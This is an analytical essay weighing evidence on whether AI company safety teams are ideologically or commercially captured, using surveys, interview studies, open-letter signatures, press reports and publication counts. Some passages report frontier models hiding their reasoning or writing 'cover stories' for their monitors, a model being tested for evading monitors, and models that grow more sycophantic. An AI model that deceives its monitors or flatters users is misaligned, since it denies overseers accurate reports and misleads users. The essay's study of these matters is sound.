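Critics who picture safety teams as young, white and male often rely on data about EA, but most respondents to the movement's 2024 survey have no connection to an AI company's safety team. Nolan and Forlini report that the respondents were largely young, white and male, and also highly educated. The survey describes people who identify with EA closely enough to answer it, including many whose main interest is global poverty or animal welfare. A safety team can also include people who have never had anything to do with EA.

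The survey can also miss relevant people. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's own forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. They may have the outlook that critics have in mind but never fill in an EA survey. The error therefore runs in both directions, and adjusting the percentages can't fix it.

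Demographics are a poor guide to priorities. Many engineering teams are mostly male but have no interest in extinction risk. To test for ideological capture, a researcher would have to ask a safety team's members how they heard about the job, who paid for their earlier work, and which harms they would address with an extra million dollars.

### The *Stanford Review*'s claim of coordination

In October 2026 the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026). Wang alleges "a premeditated effort" by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. He says the network exploited the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter that followed and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

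On 21 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, each introduced a bill on advanced AI. On 28 July, the employees published their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

Wang relies largely on public records, such as campaign donations, forum accounts, job histories and funders' disclosures. Anthropic ranks first among contributors to Obernolte's campaign committee and second among contributors to Lieu's. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support. Page Hedley and Steven Adler lead Guidelight. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories while at OpenAI in 2017. Hedley has had an EA Forum account since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016, and advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. In April,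 Adler donated to a political committee funded mostly by Public First, a group funded mainly by Anthropic.

Some of the links are weaker than they look. Wang notes that Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but Hedley held that post in 2024 and 2025, after the fund had collapsed in 2022. Adler's earlier job at the Roots of Progress Institute is poor evidence of a conspiracy against progress, since the institute exists to promote it. An account on a web forum is also a weak link, because anyone can open one.

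The larger problem is that knowing the same people doesn't show that anyone carried out a plan. A message or draft from before 21 July that laid out how to use such an incident would be evidence of premeditation. Congress's quick response isn't evidence of it, because Obernolte introduced an amended version of an existing bill. The letter openly named the two non-profits, and advocacy groups normally help people organise. Their role also doesn't explain why 1,300 people at competing companies agreed to sign.

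Wang does show that several groups that favour slowing down have overlapping funders and acquaintances. A legislator who hears from three of them shouldn't assume that they reached their views independently. The records are therefore relevant to the claim that safety advocates have captured public policy, but much less so to safety teams, because they don't cover what the teams test, whom they hire or how often executives take their advice. Anthropic's donations may reflect its founders' convictions, or the company may want rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors can.

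### Ethics staff inside technology firms

Researchers know more about the daily work of responsible-AI and ethics staff, because many have interviewed them. In 2019 Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd argued that ethics work in technology companies conflicts with three common beliefs: that social problems have technical solutions, that the most able people rise to the top, and that markets should decide. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues built on that analysis by looking for practical obstacles to ethics work.

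The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff at technology and consulting firms with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. They also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined to be interviewed because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four participants refused to be recorded. The refusals to take part could bias the results either way, since both the most frightened and the most contented employees had reasons to stay silent.

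The interviewees struggled because product managers controlled the time and money. They seldom met open hostility. Executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious change would cause a delay. One interviewee remembered being told, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Several said advice was much easier to follow at the design stage, because nothing had to be rebuilt.

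Performance metrics made this worse. Companies judged teams by a few numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and promotions depended on them. A doctoral student whom the study calls James interned at a company whose revenue depended on user engagement. His job was to find real-life evidence of harm from the platform that was strong enough to prove the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by slowing the product down. He never saw any evidence that met this standard. A gain in engagement shows up in the company's data within days, whereas harm may appear months later, outside the platform, among people the company doesn't track. A company that won't slow a product down without proof of harm will therefore nearly always leave it unchanged.

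Most ethics staff couldn't order a change, so they relied on goodwill, and whether a problem got fixed could depend on personal relationships. One looked for the person with the most informal influence on each product team and made sure they attended the meeting. Another described having to contact engineers often enough to get an answer without annoying them. A third, called Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them "make a better product".

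Kate's tactic is sensible, but it shows how commercial pressure can distort a team's judgement without anyone giving an order. Some harms are easy to present as product flaws. A speech recogniser that fails on certain accents is unfair and also works badly. But a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking until three in the morning may look excellent on every metric the company collects. Staff who succeed only when they raise the first kind of problem may gradually stop raising the second, and after a few years might not notice that they have stopped.

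Frequent reorganisations destroyed the relationships this influence depended on. James had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects earlier staff had tried. A reorganisation is a nuisance for a product manager, who keeps the formal power of the job, but an ethics worker who depends on personal favours may have to rebuild those relationships. OpenAI's regrouping of its safety teams in July 2026 could have similarly set back anyone there who relied on informal contacts, even if it made the formal reporting lines clearer.

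Objecting was also bad for people's careers. One interviewee, Dave, had started the ethics programme at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem close to a launch and then had to blow the whistle without protection. Interviewees from marginalised groups felt this danger more strongly, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

A director called Siva told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because issues of that kind "rarely surface" at a well-managed firm. Academics had repeatedly criticised the same company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

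### Whether these obstacles are common

The main complaint in the sample of 25 also appears in most of the wider research, which makes it less likely to reflect only a few badly run companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them mentioned that companies often gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues reported this in 2021, and researchers were still reporting it in 2025. Leaders often pushed back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Short deadlines led to superficial tests for bias, and understaffing led to burnout.

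The count overstates how much independent evidence there is. Most of the studies used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments. About 80% included participants from the United States, but only nine included anyone from Asia. Like people in most jobs, those who do responsible-AI work may also be inclined to think their work deserves more resources. But five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how badly technology companies treat this work.

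Deng and colleagues also found progress. Before 2023, many developers had never tested a system for fairness, and those who had often did it on their own initiative. Later studies describe specialised jobs and established testing procedures. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they said AI ethics had come to be seen as more important. At some companies, good documentation of how a model performs now counts towards employees' performance targets. This resembles advice Dave received early in his career, that persuading the chief executive to adopt a central metric for ethics would change everything.

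People can meet targets without reducing any harm. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) deals with employees who have to consider responsible AI in their jobs but don't particularly want to champion it. Drawing on earlier research, it warns that reviews in fast-moving, profit-driven companies can turn into box-ticking. Many startup employees recognise that they should test for bias, but they are trying to keep the company alive and have no dedicated team to do the testing.

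Laws seem to have changed companies' behavior more reliably than persuasion has. In all four surveys in Deng and colleagues' review that compared concerns, practitioners ranked privacy first, and privacy was also where regulation was strongest. This fits the prediction that a commercially captured company will pay for safeguards that officials demand. Even so, some firms in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone who knew how to do it.

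This research covers only ethics staff, and some of it may not apply to people who work on catastrophic risk. OpenAI's testers of dangerous capabilities have a defined role in its release process, which most of Ali and colleagues' interviewees would have wanted. Alignment researchers can often show that their work makes a product more useful, so they have less persuading to do. But they face the same launch dates, and a warning about a disaster that has never happened is even harder to prove with company data than a warning about bias. If catastrophic-risk teams still have more authority than ethics teams at the same company, commercial pressure alone does not explain the difference well.

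A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of each project and sent sensitive cases to a committee for approval. They mostly liked this process because the outcome depended less on whom they knew. But review alone does not ensure that companies act on the recommendations. In a 2022 survey by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, which Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the audited organisation never carried out.

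## Surveys, a forecasting experiment and petitions: what staff and experts believe

Interviews can explain how a belief spreads through a group, but surveys are better for measuring how many people hold it, provided the right people answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the largest survey on AI risk, in which AI Impacts questioned thousands of researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Roughly 40% of the respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI above 10%. They were a minority, but it's hard to believe that so many researchers picked up the worry in one social circle.

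### Two clusters of belief

Field wanted to know why experts' estimates of "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, range from almost zero to 99%. The survey reached 1,090 people by email, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10%) replied. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives the average rating for six of them. AGI here means AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

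| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare of their own that matters | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
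| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Respondents who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own were also more likely to think that the risks were overstated and that someone could always switch a system off. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives for control and self-preservation, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field calls these two worldviews "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

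Many people agree with statements from each cluster. Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. That is a sensible position for someone who thinks a danger is real but exaggerated by the people who warn about it most loudly.

The safety researchers answered differently from everyone else in the table, as the claim of ideological capture would predict. But their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in one training programme, the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which paid for the survey. Their view that AI welfare may matter is weak support for Dan Hendrycks's warning about utilitarians in AI companies, because so few people answered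 and the statement didn't ask them to rank AI welfare against anything else.

The industry respondents disagreed most strongly with the claim that safety work wastes time. Approving of safety in a survey requires no action, so this result fits what ethics staff have told interviewers, that product teams seldom opposed their work but rarely made time for it.

The survey also had no good way to identify people whose main worry is present-day harm. Someone who thinks discrimination matters far more than runaway AI would probably agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, and so would give the same answer as someone who isn't worried about AI at all. In the free-text answers, one respondent said the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another pointed to slow damage, such as growing inequality and fake news that destroys a shared view of the world.

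Some of the answers are probably out of date. Field collected them during a summer fellowship and published them in February 2025. Only 27% of the respondents thought that existing methods could produce AGI, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about. Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* that an Anthropic mathematician has since used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

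### Eight weeks of argument

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from ignorance of the safety literature. Of the respondents, 63% knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that an advanced AI would seek things like self-preservation whatever its final goal. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only -0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The causation may also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about the danger. Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story. Opinions barely moved, and Field couldn't establish that any of the texts had an effect.

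A short excerpt may not be enough to change anyone's mind. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more demanding experiment, published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all experts on the subject, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and the other two were experts.

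For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that events would mostly settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

At the start of the experiment, the median sceptic saw a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant saw a 25% chance. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The gap shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its forecasts, and many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments.

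The experiment is good evidence against the idea that people disagree about AI risk because they haven't heard the other side. Both groups could summarise their opponents' arguments well, and the sceptics, who changed their views least, had done the most work. But the experiment was small, and the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly. People with less settled views might have changed their minds more.

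The two groups agreed on more than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, such as causing a collapse in population or in human wellbeing. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

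Some of this disagreement came from general assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. The worried group was also readier to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records should count heavily against this one. That's a reasonable point, although superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting events in 2100.

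Even the best cruxes would do little to close the gap. One of the top ones was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The sceptics said real demonstrations of this kind would move them more than theory. The experiment would be worth repeating now, after the attack on Hugging Face.

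Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Being swayed by peers could be rational, since a well-informed colleague who changes position has probably seen something important. It could also be conformity, and if so the sceptics were as prone to it as the worried group. A company that hired sceptics to balance its safety team should therefore expect lasting disagreement, and would still have to decide how to divide staff and computing power.

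### Alignment researchers on their own field

In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom responded through a post on the forum LessWrong. Most of the organisations they named were non-profits, universities and training programmes, but some respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

Fewer than one in ten respondents thought that current methods would solve alignment before AGI arrived, according to AE Studio. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that roughly two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. Yet most rejected the idea that alignment research and more capable AI are mutually exclusive goals. Someone with both views can work at an AI company with a clear conscience while hoping that the whole industry slows down. That is convenient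 for AI company employees, but most of the organisations in the survey don't sell AI models.

The researchers were bad at guessing what their colleagues thought. They expected others in the field to see alignment and capabilities work as incompatible, but most didn't. They also expected their colleagues to predict AGI within five years, which most didn't.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a similar mistake among about 250 effective altruists who took a parallel survey. They predicted that their community would rate AI risk and other threats to humanity's existence as the most promising causes, but their own favourites included global health and animal welfare. They also predicted that more than 40% would agree that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, but only about a quarter did.

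An imagined consensus can still affect a safety team. A researcher who wrongly thinks everyone else expects AGI within five years may keep quiet about their own longer forecast, or drop a project that would take six years to produce results. If enough people do this, a view can dominate a team even though most members don't hold it. The survey shows that alignment researchers misjudge each other's views, but it doesn't show that they censor themselves as a result.

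The survey probably missed people who work on safety at a company but never read LessWrong, which weakens it as evidence of how uniform the field is. The respondents were mostly under 30, men outnumbered women by about nine to one, and only four called themselves conservative. Berg and colleagues also had some stake in the gloomy result, because AE Studio promotes neglected approaches to alignment and the finding suggests that the field needs them.

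Safety researchers agree much less than their reputation suggests when they have to choose between particular projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a test of whether AI models can recognise good safety research. Building it required finding out how often people agree, so ten safety researchers judged research proposals. The judges came from MATS, a fellowship for safety researchers, and Constellation, a research centre, and had between six months and four years of experience. Claude wrote the 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions.

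Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preference between two proposals on the same question with the preferences of the pair who weren't in that researcher's discussion. Before any discussion, these preferences agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

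Discussion didn't help much in general. The overall rate afterwards was 49%, and it was clearly above chance, at 68%, only when a researcher felt strongly confident. Researchers felt that confident in only 65 of the 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues reached the benchmark's estimated 77% by keeping only confident judgements in which the researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and by also comparing proposals on different questions. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time.

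Some disagreements were trivial, such as when one person had misread a proposal. Others were about how well a technique would work. One AI model wrote all the proposals, so many pairs may have been about equally good, which would make agreement harder.

These results are evidence against the idea that safety researchers all apply one doctrine. If they did, ten people from two closely connected institutions should have agreed more often. But every proposal was about AI safety, and the research questions came mostly from proposals in Anthropic's own fellowship programme. The judges never had to choose between a project on deceptive models and one on, say, chatbots that encourage eating disorders. People can agree completely that a team should work on deceptive models and still disagree about every experiment.

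### Signatures on two letters

None of these studies looks at AI company staff alone, so signatures on open letters are useful, if crude, evidence of what those staff think. Two examples are the 2023 letter calling for Sam Altman's return to OpenAI and the 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier*.

After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned.

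A much smaller share of OpenAI's employees signed the 2026 petition. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) reports 394 OpenAI signers. The company had grown a great deal by then, and Lee (2026) put its headcount in the thousands in February. About 20% signed if it had 2,000 employees, 10% if it had 4,000, and 5% if it had 8,000.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the launch-day list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 signers. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The 191 signers at Google were about 0.1% of its roughly 187,000 employees, but most Google employees don't build AI models, so the share among those who do must be higher.

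OpenAI's staff had reasons to sign the 2023 letter besides loyalty to their chief executive, so its higher signing rate doesn't show that they cared more about him than about the dangers of AI. The company might have fallen apart, and a planned share sale that would have made many employees rich was at risk. There was also social pressure, because when nine colleagues in ten have signed something, people notice who hasn't. Even Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed. The 2026 petition didn't create the same pressure, because most people didn't sign it.

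The petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also asks for little. It describes "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signature count gives equal weight to Leo Gao of OpenAI, who commented that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, who wrote more cautiously of a "possible need for coordination mechanisms".

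Support from senior people made the petition easy to sign. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. Anthropic's endorsement, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noted that the company's chief executive and several co-founders had signed. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google, also signed, which gave junior researchers on their teams a reason to sign whether or not they agreed with the petition.

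Even so, 267 of the launch-day signers, almost a quarter, kept their names off the public list. Some may have feared their managers, but others could have been avoiding online abuse or thinking of a future employer. Among employees who didn't sign, some might have wanted training to stop at once and found the petition too weak, while others might have agreed with it but distrusted the US government.

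The launch-day list is better evidence of who worries than of how many do. Many signers gave no job title, but those who did include people who train models, a recruiter, salespeople and Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. Concern about the pace of AI clearly extends beyond safety teams. Critics could take this as a sign that the safety teams' outlook has spread through the companies, but many kinds of employees could also have watched the same models improve and drawn the same conclusion.

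Staff have also organised over harms other than extinction. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous warfare. The Pentagon was negotiating with both companies at the time, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Lee counted 176 signers from Google and 47 from OpenAI while the letter was still open for signatures. Signing it probably took more courage than signing a petition that management had endorsed, because these employees were pressing their own companies during negotiations.

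The risk of speaking out depends on a person's job. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) explains that top AI researchers are so scarce that companies have offered the most sought-after ones pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. These researchers can criticise company strategy in public because their employers badly want to keep them, a protection that a recruiter who signs a petition doesn't have.

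It has limits for researchers as well. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. In their letter to the company's oversight bodies, they dispute this and say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have a grievance and are describing other people's feelings. But if they are right, a petition in the winter of 2026 would attract fewer OpenAI names than the one in July, even if nobody had become less worried.

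### What anonymous employees told reporters

People who are afraid to sign a letter may still talk to a journalist. Mills's Axios report of 24 November 2026 drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that unreleased models were becoming so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. In internal tests, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

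The sources disagreed about what to do. Some insiders thought researchers could still solve the problem of control. Others weren't convinced and said the companies should stop training new models entirely. There was also debate about keeping the most powerful models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

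Both sides of this split worried about losing control of AI, but they disagreed about whether more research could prevent it. That differs from the usual picture of a safety faction fighting a commercial one. Someone who thinks the problem is fixable has a reason to stay and work on it, which is also what the employer wants. Several employees did fear that executives would choose profit over safety, and some felt that their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

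People who spoke openly have also supported the technical claims. In September, OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that models were becoming so aware of their situation that researchers were losing the ability to evaluate them (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*). OpenAI's own tests of Astra suggested the same problem.

The claims about what employees think are much harder to check. Two dozen people are a tiny part of two companies with thousands of staff between them, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. An employee who wants training to stop has much more reason to risk a job by calling a reporter than one who is content with the company's safety work, which probably makes staff look more alarmed than they are. Fear of dismissal has the opposite effect, because it keeps worried employees quiet too. "Many employees" could mean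 fifty or a thousand, and Mills doesn't say how many sources took each side.

Retellings also made the split seem sharper. In Mills's account, some insiders think the control problem is fixable. Wright, summarizing the split for Gizmodo, wrote that they believe humanity will always be able to outsmart and control AI, however powerful it becomes, which hardly anyone who works on the problem would say.

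To find out how its staff are divided, either company could have an outside firm poll them anonymously on whether to continue training larger models. The firm could report the answers and response rates separately for safety, product and policy staff.

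## Publication counts: which risks company research covers

Published papers are an incomplete public record of what companies' safety teams work on. Researchers collect papers from a fixed period, sort them by topic, and compare how often companies and universities write about each topic. Universities are a useful comparison because they don't sell chatbots, but they aren't a neutral standard, since their choice of topics depends on who funds them and what data they can get.

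### Companies compared with universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to identify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability.

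Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the researchers divided the credit among them. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper. Counted this way, the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. Safety and reliability made up about 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities', so the companies weren't neglecting safety as a whole.

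A language model then sorted the safety papers into eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, risks after release, ethics and bias, AI agents, interpretability, policy, and privacy and security. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, and their output in both grew quickly. Ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities. The companies' choices also influence other researchers, because Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were each cited far more for safety research than any of the six universities.

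Most of this work examines models before release. Even among the papers on testing, only about 15–35% dealt substantively with systems in public use. Strauss and colleagues looked for research on harm in everyday use by searching the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for terms related to eight risk areas.

The results need adjusting because the universities published more papers overall. The companies published about 0.43 papers for every university paper (1,527 ÷ 3,578). The universities had 53 papers that mentioned misinformation or related problems such as phishing. At the same ratio, the companies would have had about 23 (53 × 0.43), but they had 8. The table repeats this calculation for the other areas.

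| Risk area | University papers | Company papers expected | Company papers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 23 | 8 |
| Medicine | 53 | 23 | 9 |
| Finance | 36 | 15 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 12 | 24 |
| Influence on behaviour | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 6 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The companies published far less than expected in only three areas: misinformation, medicine and finance. They published twice as much as expected on accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, and about as much as expected on the rest. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers touched on any of the eight areas. Strauss and his co-authors call this severe neglect by the companies, but by their own figures the universities did only slightly better.

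Some of the gaps have innocent explanations. For example, several of these universities have medical schools, whose papers are likely to contain the medical search terms, such as "hospital" and "clinician". The gap for misinformation is harder to explain, and it is too large to be likely by chance. The figure for influence on behaviour may overstate the companies' work on that risk, because the search terms included "reward hacking", a standard topic in alignment research. Neither group had any papers on addiction to chatbots or on people forming relationships with them.

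Strauss and colleagues blame both money and ideology. Companies racing to sell AI have little reason to publish findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. Alignment and testing research also grew out of fear of extinction. Researchers with that fear see the model itself as the source of danger, so they will study its goals before the filters, moderation and other parts of the product around it. Only four papers in the collection examined moderation and filtering.

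Both explanations are plausible, but the study can't show how much each contributes. The accuracy figure fits the commercial explanation best, since customers abandon a product that gives false information. The figures for medicine and finance fit it less well, because hospitals and banks are customers too. Companies that build general-purpose models may leave specialised uses to the businesses that buy the models.

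### Safety research that companies have reason to do

One way to separate the two motives is to look only at research on catastrophic risk and see which parts of it the companies prefer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) does this for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It covers 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigns each to one approach. Because the count deliberately excludes other research, it can't show whether the companies neglected discrimination or other present-day harm.

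Improvements to reinforcement learning from human feedback and related methods accounted for 39% of the papers. Interpretability made up 24%, robustness to unusual inputs 13%, and tests for dangerous capabilities 11%. No other approach made up more than 4%. One paper covered "model organisms", models that researchers train to deceive or misbehave so that they can test safety methods on them. No papers covered interactions between AI systems or ways to control a system that may be working against its developer.

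Delaney and colleagues then asked whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful. Human feedback, which OpenAI and others developed as a safety technique, also makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to insult a customer. Interpretability may help with compliance, since many governments were considering rules that would require AI decisions to be explainable. The researchers expected these benefits to give companies little extra incentive to work on model organisms, interactions between AI systems, or systems that are safe by design. They suggested that governments and philanthropists might have to fund this work.

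A team preoccupied with AI takeover should have been especially interested in model organisms and control, yet only one of the 80 papers was about either. This is evidence of commercial influence within catastrophic-risk research, but it isn't conclusive. Someone who fears takeover could also think human feedback is the best defence, and some of the neglected approaches were new. Company research has also changed since 2024. By 2026, OpenAI was testing whether Astra could evade its monitors, which is the kind of test that control research involves.

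An error in the code made the first version of the count miss some relevant papers, and Delaney and his colleagues published a correction. They also left the companies' values out of their analysis. All three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but it was unclear which kinds of research those values would favour.

### Safetywashing

Counting papers also assumes that a paper labelled "safety" is about safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked this for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure progress. The title refers to presenting improvements in a model's general ability as improvements in safety. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, later warned about utilitarian influence in AI companies.

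They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into one ability score per model. They weighted the tests so that this score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71% (in statistical terms, the score is the first principal component). They then ranked the models by ability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means the opposite order.

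For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety benchmark that correlates with them about as strongly measures little that they don't. Ren and his co-authors considered a correlation below 40% low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts; used in scalable oversight research | 88.8% |
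| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions; used in scalable oversight research | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids American stereotypes | 28.5% |
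| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Doesn't fill gaps in a story with stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A company can improve its results on the first five benchmarks by training a bigger model. That won't reliably help with bias, a subject on which companies published much less than universities. It won't reliably help with sycophancy either, since more capable models were more sycophantic. Sycophancy is a partial exception to the companies' low output on such problems, because Anthropic published several papers on it. One found that people sometimes prefer a convincing, agreeable answer to a correct one. That result is awkward for Anthropic, which trains its models on people's preferences.

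A company can also choose the version of a test that makes its models look better. BBQ has a second set of questions whose answers are in the text, and scores on this set have a 76.8% correlation with ability. BBQ's designers included the set as a point of comparison, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind cited it as a measure of safety.

The test compares different models, so it doesn't show whether a particular training method works. A method could make a model more truthful without making it better at mathematics, even if the two usually improve together. A property can also matter for safety even if it improves automatically as models become more capable. Most of the 26 models were small by the standards of 2026, so the correlations may no longer hold.

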